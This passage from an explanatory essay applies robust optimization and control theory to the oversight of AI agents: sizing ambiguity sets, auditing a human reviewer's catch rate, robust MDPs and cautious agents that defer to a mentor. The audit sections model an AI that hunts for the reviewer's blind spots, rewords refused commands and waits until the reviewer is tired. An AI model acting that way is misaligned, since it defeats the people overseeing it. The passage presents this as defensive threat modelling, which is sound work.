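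Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved that this happens whenever the decision is adjustable and the value curve is smooth and bends downwards everywhere. If δ is the amount of robustness, variance falls in proportion to δ but expected value only in proportion to δ², apart from small terms that vanish as the data accumulate. They tested this on a portfolio of ten groups of industrial shares, using only 50 months of returns. With δ = 3, they estimated that the variance of the investor's utility fell by 42 percent and its expected value by 0.07 percent.

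This doesn't hold for every problem. The shop's profit has sharp corners instead of a smooth peak, and according to the 2026 paper, a 10 percent reduction in sensitivity there lowers expected profit by 22 percent. The agent's designer has only three policies to choose from, so even the smallest step towards caution, from allowing actions to working on a copy, reduces the expected value by 42 percent, although it also reduces the standard deviation by 80 percent.

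When caution reduces expected profit this much, Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the system. They gave the shop the right, for a fee, to return unsold items to the supplier. With the same order and expected profit, sensitivity fell from 186 to 178, and the shop could gain robustness while giving up less expected profit. They set the fee at the option's average payout, but a real supplier would probably charge more. The option works because it pays out when sales are poor. A backup of the files helps a coding agent in the same way, because it is most useful after a bad deletion.

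### Ways to set the size

The most common method is to choose a confidence level, usually 90, 95 or 99 percent, and make the set large enough to contain the true model with that probability. In the portfolio example, a 95 percent level corresponded to a δ of 58, although Gotoh and colleagues judged values between 2 and 5 reasonable from the estimated trade-off. Lowering the level to 90 percent reduced δ only to 55. They tested the resulting portfolios on three later periods and found low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

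Part of the reason is probably that the set has to cover errors in all 50 probabilities at once, including errors that would not harm the investor. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) avoids this by limiting errors only in the direction that raises the expected cost. The method uses part of the data to find a good decision and the rest to calculate an upper limit on its average cost. The set then contains every model in which the decision's average cost is within this limit. For a reviewer who handles twenty types of command, the designer would put a limit on the total expected harm instead of requiring an accurate catch rate for each type.

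Another option is to try several sizes on data held back from the calculation and keep the one with the best average result. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports simulations in which the controllers first improved as the set grew and then, in several cases, got worse. The best size depended on the true probabilities, which a designer doesn't have, so the designer has to use held-back data instead. But choosing by the average ignores the benefit of lower variance, and in the portfolio example this method chose no robustness at all. It also handles rare harm badly. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and gets through, a test on 500 actions contains no such action 61 percent of the time, and caution then appears to reduce usefulness without preventing any harm.

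*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead checks how often the loss in batches of test data stays within the limit guaranteed for each size. If none of the sizes reaches the target rate, it keeps doubling the largest until one does. This tests the guarantee itself, but the batches may still not include a rare disaster.

A designer can also start from a performance target and find the largest set for which the worst-case value still meets it. If the agent is worth running only when it contributes at least 0.5 per action, the reviewer has to catch at least 75.5 percent of bad actions. The designer can then check whether the evidence supports that catch rate.

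Gotoh and colleagues prefer to plot expected value against variance for a range of sizes and pick a point by eye. They draw many new samples from the original data, find the robust decision for each sample and size, and test those decisions on the original data. The average results for each size form a frontier, and the designer stops adding caution where reducing variance further worsens expected value too much. The designer must still judge how much variance matters. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) similarly lists ways to choose a set's size, one of which is to treat it as a design setting that trades robustness against caution.

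### Keeping only the doubts that data can't settle

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, developed a different test for economic models. They keep only alternatives that are hard to distinguish from the nominal model with the data available, because there is little reason to keep guarding against an alternative that a large amount of data would easily have revealed if it were true.

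Suppose a statistician knows that one of two models produced the data, thinks them equally likely beforehand, and picks whichever makes the data more probable. The **detection-error probability** is the chance of picking the wrong one:

½ × P(picks the alternative when the nominal model is true) + ½ × P(picks the nominal model when the alternative is true)

The detection error probability, which is the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong model, is 0.5 when the models are impossible to tell apart and close to 0 when they are easy to tell apart. The designer chooses a threshold and keeps the alternatives above it, so a higher threshold gives a smaller set. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which applies the method to government debt, uses a threshold of 0.2, following earlier work.

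Even a long record may not show which of two models is correct. Anderson and colleagues considered 200 quarters of data, or fifty years, and an alternative model that shifts the average quarterly shock by a tenth of its standard deviation. A statistician choosing between the two models would pick the wrong one 24 percent of the time. With a shift four times as large, the error rate falls to 0.2 percent.

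Suppose an overseer's nominal catch rate is 0.9 and the designer has ten test cases. The nominal rate and an alternative rate each give a probability for every possible number of catches. The detection-error probability is half the sum of the smaller probability at each number. It is about 0.21 for an alternative rate of 0.7 and 0.06 for 0.505, the break-even rate from the cost calculation. With a threshold of 0.2, the set extends down to about 0.69, so the robust policy is to allow the actions. With a threshold of 0.05, the set includes rates below break-even, so the robust policy is to refuse. With a hundred test cases and a threshold of 0.2, the set would extend down only to about 0.84.

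*Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) presents the method as a way to keep the amount of robustness plausible. It is easier to explain than a bare value of ε, and it adapts to the problem. Anderson and colleagues found that the same penalty setting implied an alternative that was easy to detect in one economy and hard to detect in another, so a designer shouldn't copy the setting from one product to the next. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses a variant that limits how detectable every model in the set may be, whereas Hansen and Sargent originally looked only at the worst case for a particular decision. The variant lets a designer use one set size to compare several policies.

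Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the test is simplified. It compares two models at a time, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and requires the statistician to decide after a fixed amount of data. Treating the mistakes equally is a poor fit for oversight, where trusting a bad reviewer may do far more damage than distrusting a good one. The test also doesn't cover a reviewer who was good when the designer collected the data but has since become careless.

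### Auditing the reviewer

The simplest evidence about a reviewer comes from planting bad actions among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer stops. Suppose the reviewer stops 9 out of 10. The best single estimate of the catch rate is 0.9, but a worse reviewer could have had a lucky day. To find a lower limit at 95 percent confidence, the designer looks for the catch rate L at which a result this good would happen only 5 percent of the time:

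10 × L⁹ × (1 − L) + L¹⁰ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of exactly nine catches and the second is the chance of ten. The solution is L = 0.606. If the designer repeated the whole audit many times, at least 95 percent of the limits calculated this way would be below the true rate.

A catch rate of 0.606 is above the break-even rate of 0.505, so the designer can allow the actions, and the guarantee has no usefulness cost. Each action is still worth 0.20 at that catch rate. A reviewer exactly at break-even would stop nine or more of the ten only 1.2 percent of the time.

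The formula uses the fact that each planted action is either caught or missed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a more general limit that works for any score between 0 and 1. Schuurmans and Patrinos's version subtracts √(ln 20 / 20), or 0.387, from the observed rate, leaving 0.513, which is barely above break-even. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) warns that sizes from such general inequalities can be conservative. Here, the choice of formula alone lowers the limit by 0.09.

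A single case could also change the result. If the reviewer had stopped 8 of the 10, the 95 percent limit would be 0.493, just below break-even, and the robust policy would be to refuse. The designer would give up an expected 0.59 per action to avoid a possible loss of 0.02. With the same audit and a confidence level of 94 percent, the designer would have allowed everything. No fact about the agent, the reviewer or the harm justifies choosing 95 percent over 94, so a designer this close to break-even should run a larger audit before giving up the agent. If the reviewer stopped 90 out of 100, the limit would be about 0.84.

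### What the audit can't tell

The calculation assumes that the planted actions resemble the real bad ones. Suppose eight of the ten were obvious and the reviewer stopped them all, while two were subtle and the reviewer stopped one. If these rates are right and half of the real bad actions are subtle, the real catch rate is 0.75. If all of them are subtle, it is 0.5, which is below break-even. It may be lower still, because catching one of two subtle actions gives a 95 percent lower limit of only 0.025. Planting another thousand obvious actions would push the overall limit up towards 1, but the designer would know no more about subtle ones.

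The reviewer also has to behave the same way in the audit as at work. People who know they are being tested may read every prompt, then go back to skimming afterwards. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of bad actions when reading and none when skimming has to read at least 56 percent of prompts to stay above break-even. One who catches only 60.6 percent when reading has to read at least 83 percent. An audit held at nine in the morning could also be far too favourable, because the testers in Anthropic's study did much worse late in a session.

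An AI that looks for the reviewer's blind spots undermines the audit more thoroughly, because a reviewer with a blind spot for 10 percent of the planted cases can still score about 90 percent, no matter how long the audit runs. The AI may also propose bad actions more often. If 2 percent of actions are bad instead of 1 percent, the break-even catch rate rises from 0.505 to 0.755. The audit can't detect the increase in bad actions, because its designer chose how many to plant.

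### A margin for each doubt

A single confidence level accounts only for sampling error. A designer can instead start from the observed catch rate and subtract separate amounts for sampling error, changed conditions and deliberate selection.

1. For sampling error, calculate the lower limit L, separately for obvious and subtle actions if there are enough of each.
2. For changed conditions, multiply L by r, the smallest plausible ratio between the catch rate at work and the catch rate in the audit. The designer can estimate r by planting actions without warning, late in long sessions, and by basing them on incidents that really happened.
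3. For deliberate selection, multiply the remaining miss rate by k, the most by which an AI could increase the share of bad actions that the reviewer misses. To estimate k, the designer can pay people, or use another AI, to search for bad actions that get through, with as many attempts and as much feedback as the agent would have.

The catch rate that the designer can rely on is then 1 − k × (1 − r × L), or zero if this is negative. The last step is a budgeted set applied to the types of bad action, since no type can become more than k times as common. With r at 0.9 and k at 1.5, two audits that observe the same catch rate lead to different policies:

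| | 9 of 10 caught | 90 of 100 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Observed catch rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the margin for sampling error | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| After the margin for changed conditions | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| After the margin for deliberate selection | 0.32 | 0.63 |

With the smaller audit, the robust policy is to allow the actions if the designer ignores selection, but to refuse them if the designer considers it. With the larger audit, the robust policy is to allow them in both cases, with a worst-case value of about 0.25 per action. Ninety more planted actions would therefore let the designer keep the 0.79 per action that they expect the agent to contribute.

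Keeping the margins separate lets the designer see what to work on. More planted actions shrink only the margin for sampling error. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would bring r closer to 1, and limiting how often the agent can reword a refused command would lower k. If the designer already knows that the reviewer does worse at work than in audits, the nominal model should include that difference, and the margin should cover only the uncertainty about its size.

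Applying all three margins in full assumes that everything goes wrong at once. That would be too pessimistic if the agent's bad actions were accidents, and a designer who is confident that they are can set k to 1. But an agent that chooses what to propose may also be able to choose when to propose it, and it would do best to wait until the reviewer is tired. In that case, changed conditions and selection can easily be at their worst at the same time.

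The search may also turn up a type of action that the reviewer always approves. If an agent can propose only actions of that type, the catch rate will be zero, and a larger audit won't help. The designer can stop accepting the reviewer's approval as authorisation for such actions, or make the agent work on a copy. In this example, working on a copy is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches nothing.

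## Allowing for repeated decisions and feedback

The reviewer example set the harm of a bad action at 200, as if the damage happened all at once. In a long project, a mistake usually keeps doing damage until someone corrects it, so that figure depends on a guess about how long correction takes. Suppose a bad change does harm of 20 a day, and someone has a 10 percent chance of noticing it each day. It then lasts ten days on average and does harm of 200. If the daily chance of noticing is 50 percent, the harm is 40, and the agent's actions are worth allowing without a reviewer. If the chance is 5 percent, the harm is 400, and the break-even catch rate rises from 0.505 to about 0.75.

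Frequent requests for approval can also make the overseer less effective. Asking an inattentive reviewer did no harm in the off-switch game, which has only one decision, but over a long session each question tires the reviewer further. As a rough version of Anthropic's study, suppose a reviewer stops 17 percent of the dangerous commands among the first fifty prompts and 5 percent of those among later prompts. If an agent asks about all of its 100 commands and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the reviewer stops 11 percent of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the fifty that look riskiest, and these include 80 percent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands. A designer who considered each prompt separately would have the agent ask about everything, and the reviewer would stop fewer dangerous commands.

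### Correcting a project that drifts

Control theory deals with systems that someone observes and corrects again and again. Let x be how far a project has drifted from what the user wants, in either direction. In each round the agent makes a correction u, and new errors w arrive, perhaps from an unclear instruction or a wrong approval:

next x = x + u + w

The loss in each round is x² + u², where x² is the harm from drift and u² is the effort of correcting it. A correction doesn't reduce the drift until the next round, so a designer who counted only the current round's loss would never correct anything, and the drift would grow without limit.

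The average-case approach treats w as random noise, here with mean 0 and variance 1, and minimises the long-run average cost. The worst-case approach lets an adversary choose w. Larger disturbances always do more damage, so this approach measures the **worst-case amplification**, the highest possible ratio of the total cost to the total of w². Engineers call this approach H-infinity control.

In this example, the best controller under either approach corrects a fixed share k of the drift in each round, so u = −kx. Its results, for k up to 1, are

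average cost = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

worst-case amplification = 1 + 1/k²

The table compares the controller with the lowest average cost, the one with the lowest amplification, and one in between. The gain is the number that multiplies x to give the correction, and γ² is a setting explained below.

| Controller | Gain | Average cost with random noise | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.618 | 1.618 | 3.618 |
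| Robust, γ² = 4 | −0.758 | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| Strongest guarantee | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The middle controller raises the average cost by 3.4 percent and the last one by 23.6 percent. The first step therefore provides 54 percent of the available protection with 14 percent of the full increase in average cost. A small cut in the hours between reviews had only a small downside in the previous section for the same reason.

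For the first two controllers, the worst disturbance is a constant error in one direction. Random errors partly cancel out over time, but a constant error of 1 per round holds the drift at 1/k, which is about 1.6 for the nominal controller. An overseer with a consistent bias can therefore do more than twice as much damage as one who makes random mistakes of the same size. A constant bias barely affected the reward models described earlier, but here it builds up. The last controller removes all of the drift each round, so errors don't build up and an adversary gains nothing from timing or persistence.

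### Random errors and an adversary together

Most overseers make some random mistakes, and a few might also push in a harmful direction. Planning only for random mistakes can produce a controller that fails when the system differs slightly from its model, while planning only for harmful pushes tends to be overly conservative. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. Their system receives random noise w and a further disturbance δ from an adversary who has seen all the noise so far. The adversary must keep the average of δ² within a limit, and the controller minimises the expected cost under the most damaging δ.

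To solve this, Lee and colleagues first replace the budget with a price. The adversary pays γ² for each unit of δ², and the designer adjusts γ until the adversary spends the intended budget. A high γ makes attacks too expensive to matter, so the controller approaches the nominal one. In the drift example, the solution reduces to

P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1), with a gain of −(P − 1)

As γ becomes very large, P approaches 1.618. P is 1.758 at γ² = 4 and approaches 2 as γ² falls towards 2, where the guarantee is strongest. No controller can keep the cost finite if γ², the penalty on the adversary, is below 2.

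At γ² = 4, the adversary's best response adds about three quarters as much energy as the noise. Against an adversary limited to that much energy, the nominal controller has an average cost of 6.49 and the robust one 6.16. The robust controller's average cost is therefore 0.33 lower under attack, but 0.055 higher in ordinary conditions. By the rule from the cost calculation, it has the better expected result if the probability of such an adversary is above about 14 percent. A designer who thinks an attack much less likely than that should still use the nominal controller, even though the robust one adds only 3.4 percent to the cost in ordinary conditions.

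### Why some systems are cheaper to protect

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out what determines this price in larger systems. When γ is high enough, and leaving out factors that depend on other features of the system, the extra average cost of the robust controller is

- at most proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν)
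- at least proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴

Here σ² is the noise variance, ν measures how strongly the controller can move the system in the direction where it has least influence, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the nominal controller is running. Both limits shrink as 1/γ⁴, so doubling γ² should cut the loss in usefulness to about a quarter. In the drift example, raising γ² from 16 to 32 lowers this loss from 0.16 to 0.04 percent.

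**Controllability** is the extent to which corrections can move a system to where it should be. Robustness is cheap where the controller can easily correct errors of every kind, and expensive where some errors are hard to reach or where disturbances have a strong grip. The drift example shows this if a correction of u changes the drift by b × u instead of u:

| Effect of a correction, b | Average cost, nominal | Average cost, strongest guarantee | Increase |
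|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 3.6 percent |
| 1 | 1.62 | 2 | 23.6 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 5 | 95 percent |

The tradeoff between robustness and performance also depends on how well the controller can observe the error. Lee and colleagues simulated a two-part system in which the controller could move the first part only by pushing the second. Robustness reduced performance more when the link between the parts was weak. The loss was greater still when the controller had to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements of the first part alone, because poor control and poor visibility made each other worse. They saw a similar effect when they simulated balancing a pole by watching one point on it. The lower the point, the less its movement revealed and the more severe the tradeoff.

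These bounds are better for comparing systems than for calculating how much usefulness a guarantee sacrifices. In a simple estimation problem where Lee and colleagues could compute the true figure, their upper limit followed the same trend but was several orders of magnitude too high. The theory also assumes that the designer knows the equations and that they are linear, so that twice the correction has twice the effect. Human oversight doesn't work this way, because a reviewer who gets twice as many prompts may stop reading them, and no correction can restore a lost file that had no backup. In the drift example, an irreversible loss corresponds to b = 0, and the percentage increase for the strongest guarantee grows without limit as b approaches zero.

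A designer therefore shouldn't expect 3.4 percent, or any other percentage from a linear example, to hold for a coding agent. The direction of the effect probably will hold. Version control, backups and a log that people can follow make errors easier to see and reverse, so they should also reduce the usefulness lost by guarding against a bad overseer. The designer can test this by simulating whole sessions with and without an undo function and calculating the usefulness cost in each case.

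### A new worst person at every step

An agent's choices are often all-or-nothing, such as whether to run a command. A Markov decision process describes such problems by listing the states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the probabilities belong to an ambiguity set, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case over that set. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed methods for this in 2005.

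These methods assume **rectangularity**. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a set as rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices in every other state. The designer can then use a series of small calculations, for example by working backward from the last step and finding the worst probabilities and the best action at each one.

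This makes the calculation easier but can make the overseer unrealistically bad. Suppose one reviewer refuses a fixed share q of unfamiliar commands, whether they are good or bad, and the designer knows only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent can turn down a job, which is worth 0, or take it on and go through two steps. In the first, it proposes an unfamiliar command that is worth 12 if the reviewer approves it. In the second, it reads a web page with hidden instructions and proposes a command that does harm of 10 if the reviewer approves it. With one reviewer throughout, the job is worth

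12(1 − q) − 10(1 − q) = 2(1 − q)

This is positive for every possible reviewer. But a rectangular set lets the adversary choose q again at the second step:

| Reviewer | Refuses in step one | Refuses in step two | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict person | 80 percent | 80 percent | 0.4 |
| One lenient person | 20 percent | 20 percent | 1.6 |
| Worst case in a rectangular set | 80 percent | 20 percent | −5.6 |

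The robust policy for the rectangular set is to turn the job down. If the designer expects q to be 0.5, this policy gives up an expected value of 1 to guard against an impossible reviewer, one strict enough to refuse the useful command and then lenient enough to approve the harmful one.

Rectangularity adds no such penalty if the same overseer is the worst at every step. For example, when only the catch rate is uncertain, a lower rate is usually worse at every step, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing again. A designer can check whether this holds before looking for a more complicated uncertainty set.

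An adversary who can choose again before each decision also makes experience useless. Grand-Clément gives an abstract example that fits two colleagues, one who always reviews correctly and one who never does. A correct review is worth 1, and the agent doesn't know which colleague is which, so picking one at random gives an expected value of 0.5. If the colleagues stay the same, the first review shows the agent which one to ask from then on, and the expected total over ten reviews is 9.5. If an adversary can swap the colleagues before every review, the expected total is only 5.

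Sometimes the overseer can change at every step, because the prompts may go to whoever is on shift or a hostile overseer may adapt to the agent's behavior. Grand-Clément considers an adversary who can pick a different member of the ambiguity set at each step, after seeing the current state. The worst-case value of a fixed policy is then the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. Rectangularity is therefore accurate for an overseer who can change freely, but it can be far too pessimistic about one person whose habits are merely unknown.

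### Sets that remember who the overseer is

The obvious remedy is a set that links the steps, so that a reviewer who is strict now must be strict later. Such sets, called non-rectangular, are much harder to work with. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the usual equations for solving the problem state by state don't apply to them. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard with these sets, meaning that no known method solves every large problem in a reasonable time. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that finding an approximate answer can be just as hard.

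Researchers have looked for sets in between. The strictest form of rectangularity lets the adversary choose separately for each pair of state and action. A milder form requires one choice per state, so the adversary can't adapt to the action the agent picks there. This can make the policy less cautious, but the reviewer can still change at every step.

Another approach limits how often the overseer can be bad. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) allows only a fixed number of states to differ from the nominal model, much like the budget of uncertainty in the bag-packing example. In the two-step job, if the nominal q is 0.5 and only one step can differ from it, the worst-case value rises from −5.6 to −2.6. The agent would still reject the job, so the limit helps less here than knowing that the reviewer is one person.

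Grand-Clément describes a version of this model that the designer can solve by adding a count of the adversary's departures to the state. But the agent can keep this count only if departures are observable. One wrong approval doesn't show whether the reviewer has become careless or made an ordinary mistake, so someone would have to investigate each case before the agent could update the count.

A third family assumes that a few unknown factors determine the probabilities everywhere. This might suit a person, whose attention and strictness could explain most of their answers, but Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case can be NP-hard even with a single factor. The problem is manageable if rewards don't depend on which state comes next, but a policy's worst-case value is then the same as for a rectangular set, so the designer gains no usefulness. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty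 Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches a broader version of this conclusion. Sets of this kind that work with step-by-step methods may describe the uncertainty better, but they don't give a truly different assessment of how well a policy performs.

The difficulty is less serious for a designer who needs a good policy but not necessarily the best one. Finding the best policy can be NP-hard even with only two possible overseers, but checking a given policy against both takes just two simulations. If only the share q is unknown, the designer can simulate whole sessions at twenty values of q between 0.2 and 0.8, keeping q fixed within each session, and score the policy by its lowest average result. They can compare the nominal policy, the rectangular one and a few others this way. In the two-step example, this would show that the job is worth taking.

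### Pessimism about the world and trust in a person

All of these methods need a rough idea of what can happen in each state, including disastrous states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent could learn this only by experiencing every failure it is supposed to avoid. Their idealised agent starts with beliefs about a very large collection of possible worlds and updates them from experience.

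The agent ranks these world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models it kept. Suppose it has four models with probabilities of 60, 25, 11 and 4 percent. The first three predict that a new shortcut will work well, and the fourth predicts that it will be disastrous. If β is 0.95, the agent keeps the first three models and takes the shortcut, but if β is 0.97, it keeps all four and avoids the shortcut.

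An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it has a mentor, usually a person, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

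Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's results eventually become at least as good as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, rather than merely imitating the mentor.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a limit on how hard it is to recognise, the agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past experience can't rule this model out. As long as the agent keeps it in mind, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first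 is at most

(1 − β) / (the initial probability of that model)

The designer doesn't need to describe the event or even think of it. But if the model starts with a probability of one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 percent requires a β of 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives no protection. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because experience eliminates wrong models and makes this one more probable.

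Such a high β is likely to make the agent much less useful. The first author, michaelcohen (2020), wrote in a forum post with the same title as the paper that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is probably less likely to do better than a human. He didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. Rohin Shah, a researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that it might end up always deferring. The proof shows that deferring eventually becomes rare, but sets no limit on how long that takes, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still defer on nearly every decision for longer than anyone would use it.

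Nobody can run the full design, because it involves too many world-models. Cohen suggested approximating it with a second system that searches for a simple explanation of past observations under which the agent's plan would turn out badly. He acknowledged that such shortcuts might lose the safety guarantee. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003, in which extreme pessimism, or always planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

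The agent is pessimistic about its environment but trusts its mentor. The theorem allows an unprecedented event if the mentor causes it, and after that the agent no longer has the same reason to avoid it. If a thief with a stolen password acts as the mentor and deletes a shared server, the guarantee no longer covers the next deletion.

However, the agent relies on its mentor only to avoid choosing disastrous actions, whereas approval prompts rely on a reviewer to recognise them. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone might fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions that they would never carry out themselves. Many developers who would click through a prompt to delete forty branches, for example, would never type that command. Having the developer act may therefore be safer than asking for approval, but it takes more of the developer's time, which should be counted in the usefulness cost.

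A designer who also doubts the mentor would have to include bad mentors in the ambiguity set. Deferring would then have its own worst case, so the agent would no longer have a safe option when it was unsure.

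## Relaxing caution as evidence about people arrives

A designer has to choose the starting size of the ambiguity set before anyone has used the system, so the set is often too wide for the people who end up using it. But the system can narrow the set as it receives evidence about those people, so a competent overseer faces the full loss of usefulness only at first.

Much of the experimental work on relaxing caution concerns robots that move near people. These people don't approve anything, but the robot faces a similar choice between planning for what a person will probably do and planning for the worst they could do. The robot can check its prediction within seconds, whereas with a coding agent, weeks may pass before someone notices a bad approval.

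### Checking predictions against behaviour

Suppose a small drone has to cross a room where someone is walking. If it predicts that the person will go straight to the door, it can pass close behind them. If it predicts that they might turn in any direction, it has to take a long detour. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a drone adjust its confidence in its predictions according to how well they had matched the person's movements so far.

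Their model gives each possible step a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q measures how well the step serves the goal that the drone attributes to the person. A high β puts nearly all the probability on the direct route, while a β of zero makes every direction equally likely. (In the earlier formula for a noisily rational overseer, a high β meant many errors.) Fisac and colleagues treat β as the drone's confidence in its own model, though researchers often read it as the person's rationality. Someone who swerves around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, and looks irrational only because the drone's model doesn't include the spill.

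The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step. Suppose, for example, that there are only two values, equally likely at first. Under the confident value, the direct step has a probability of 95 percent and three other directions share the rest equally. Under the unconfident value, all four directions have a probability of 25 percent. A single sidestep cuts the probability of the confident value from 50 to 6 percent. It returns to 49 percent after two direct steps and reaches 93 percent after four. The drone also evens out the probabilities slightly between steps, so old evidence gradually loses weight.

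The drone then rejects any point on its route where the chance of a collision with the person exceeds 1 percent. It treats its own flight errors, which have a known limit, more strictly by assuming the worst case, the largest deviation that its controller allows.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one whose confidence was always very low and one whose confidence was always very high:

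| What the person did | Distance kept from the person | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| Walked around a spill unknown to the drone | adaptive drone usually kept more | adaptive drone was fastest |
| Went to two known goals, then an unknown one | similar for all three | adaptive drone was several seconds faster |

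The result for the spill is surprising because the drone that was always cautious came closer to people than the adaptive one did. This may be because a prediction spread over the whole room gives little guidance on which side to avoid. However, both fixed settings were extreme, so a moderate one might have done nearly as well as the adaptive method. Also, the walkers were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone.

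### People learn about the robot too

Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, studied a task in which people can react. Two simulated arms each have to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere on a shared table. If both go first, they are about to collide and the simulation halts them, which counts as a safety stop. If both hold back, they waste time. The researchers compared three ways of controlling the robot's arm:

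- The defensive robot assumes that the other arm will reach its own goal in whatever way delays the robot most. This is the worst-case approach.
- The selfish robot takes its fastest route and relies on the other arm to give way.
- The adaptive robot starts from the convention that the arm with the shortest clear path goes first, then infers from the other arm's movements whether its operator tends to yield or push ahead.

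In 30 trials with simulated humans of differing temperaments, the defensive robot had the fewest safety stops but took longest. The selfish robot was much faster but had the most stops. The adaptive robot was slightly faster than the selfish one and had far fewer stops, so it seemed to avoid the defensive robot's delay without giving up much safety.

Six people then took over the other arm with a gamepad, for six trials with each robot. The defensive robot was again the slowest, taking 36.2 percent longer than the selfish one to complete the whole task. But it had about as few safety stops as the selfish robot, so its caution had no measurable benefit. The adaptive robot was about as fast as the selfish one and had the most safety stops.

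Bansal and colleagues think the people were also learning. With the defensive and selfish robots, safety stops became rarer from trial to trial. With the adaptive robot, they first became more common and then levelled off. A person can soon learn to wait for a robot that always goes first, but a robot that keeps adjusting to them is harder to predict. The robot's arm also moved faster than people could move theirs, which may have made waiting the easiest response. With six participants, the study was too small for significance tests, but its results are a reason not to judge an adaptive system only on simulated people whose habits never change.

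The trial also shows that the usefulness cost depends on whether the designer measures the robot's time or that of the people working beside it. The defensive robot was the slowest at its own job, but those people finished theirs soonest.

A developer may adapt to a coding agent in the same way. A developer who is used to a prompt before every deletion may assume that nothing is being deleted when no prompt appears. If the agent then stops asking about some deletions, it becomes less cautious just as the developer relies on it more. A designer can reduce this risk by changing the rules rarely and announcing each change.

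Another approach lets the designer set how far the system assumes people might depart from its prediction. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) describes a drone that uses random search to find the human movements that would do it most harm, and then the best response to them. The drone considers only movements within a set distance of the predicted path, a restriction similar in purpose to the responsible-driver assumption described earlier. If the limit is zero, the drone plans as if its prediction were exact, while without a limit it may keep retreating from a person who is no threat.

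In simulations with up to ten people, a higher limit reduced collisions but lengthened the drone's path. Christie and Losey also had 24 participants build a Lego tower while a drone circled the room. Their drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often than one using a competing method, while completing about as many circuits. That study compared two planning methods, so it doesn't show which limit is best. The limit also stays fixed once the designer sets it, although a designer could combine the two ideas and raise it whenever the drone's recent predictions have been poor.

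### Removing possibilities from the set

An ambiguity set made up of a short list of models can shrink one model at a time. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) simulates an aircraft that gathers information at several locations while trying to avoid detection. Each location has one of three types of threat, such as a radar that is always on or one that switches on and off. At first the aircraft allows for all three types at every location and plans for the worst. Each observation changes the probabilities of the types at that location. The aircraft removes a type from the list when it becomes too improbable, and keeps only one type once that type becomes probable enough.

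As the lists shrink, the robust policy approaches the policy that would be best if the threats were known. The aircraft's expected result is guaranteed to be at least as good as the worst-case value it calculated, provided that every location's list still includes its true type. The chance that this guarantee fails is therefore no higher than the chance that a true type was wrongly removed from at least one list.

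Choi and Li compared this planner with two others, over 100 runs of 2,000 steps on a map with twelve locations. One kept all three types on every list throughout, while the other planned only for the most probable type:

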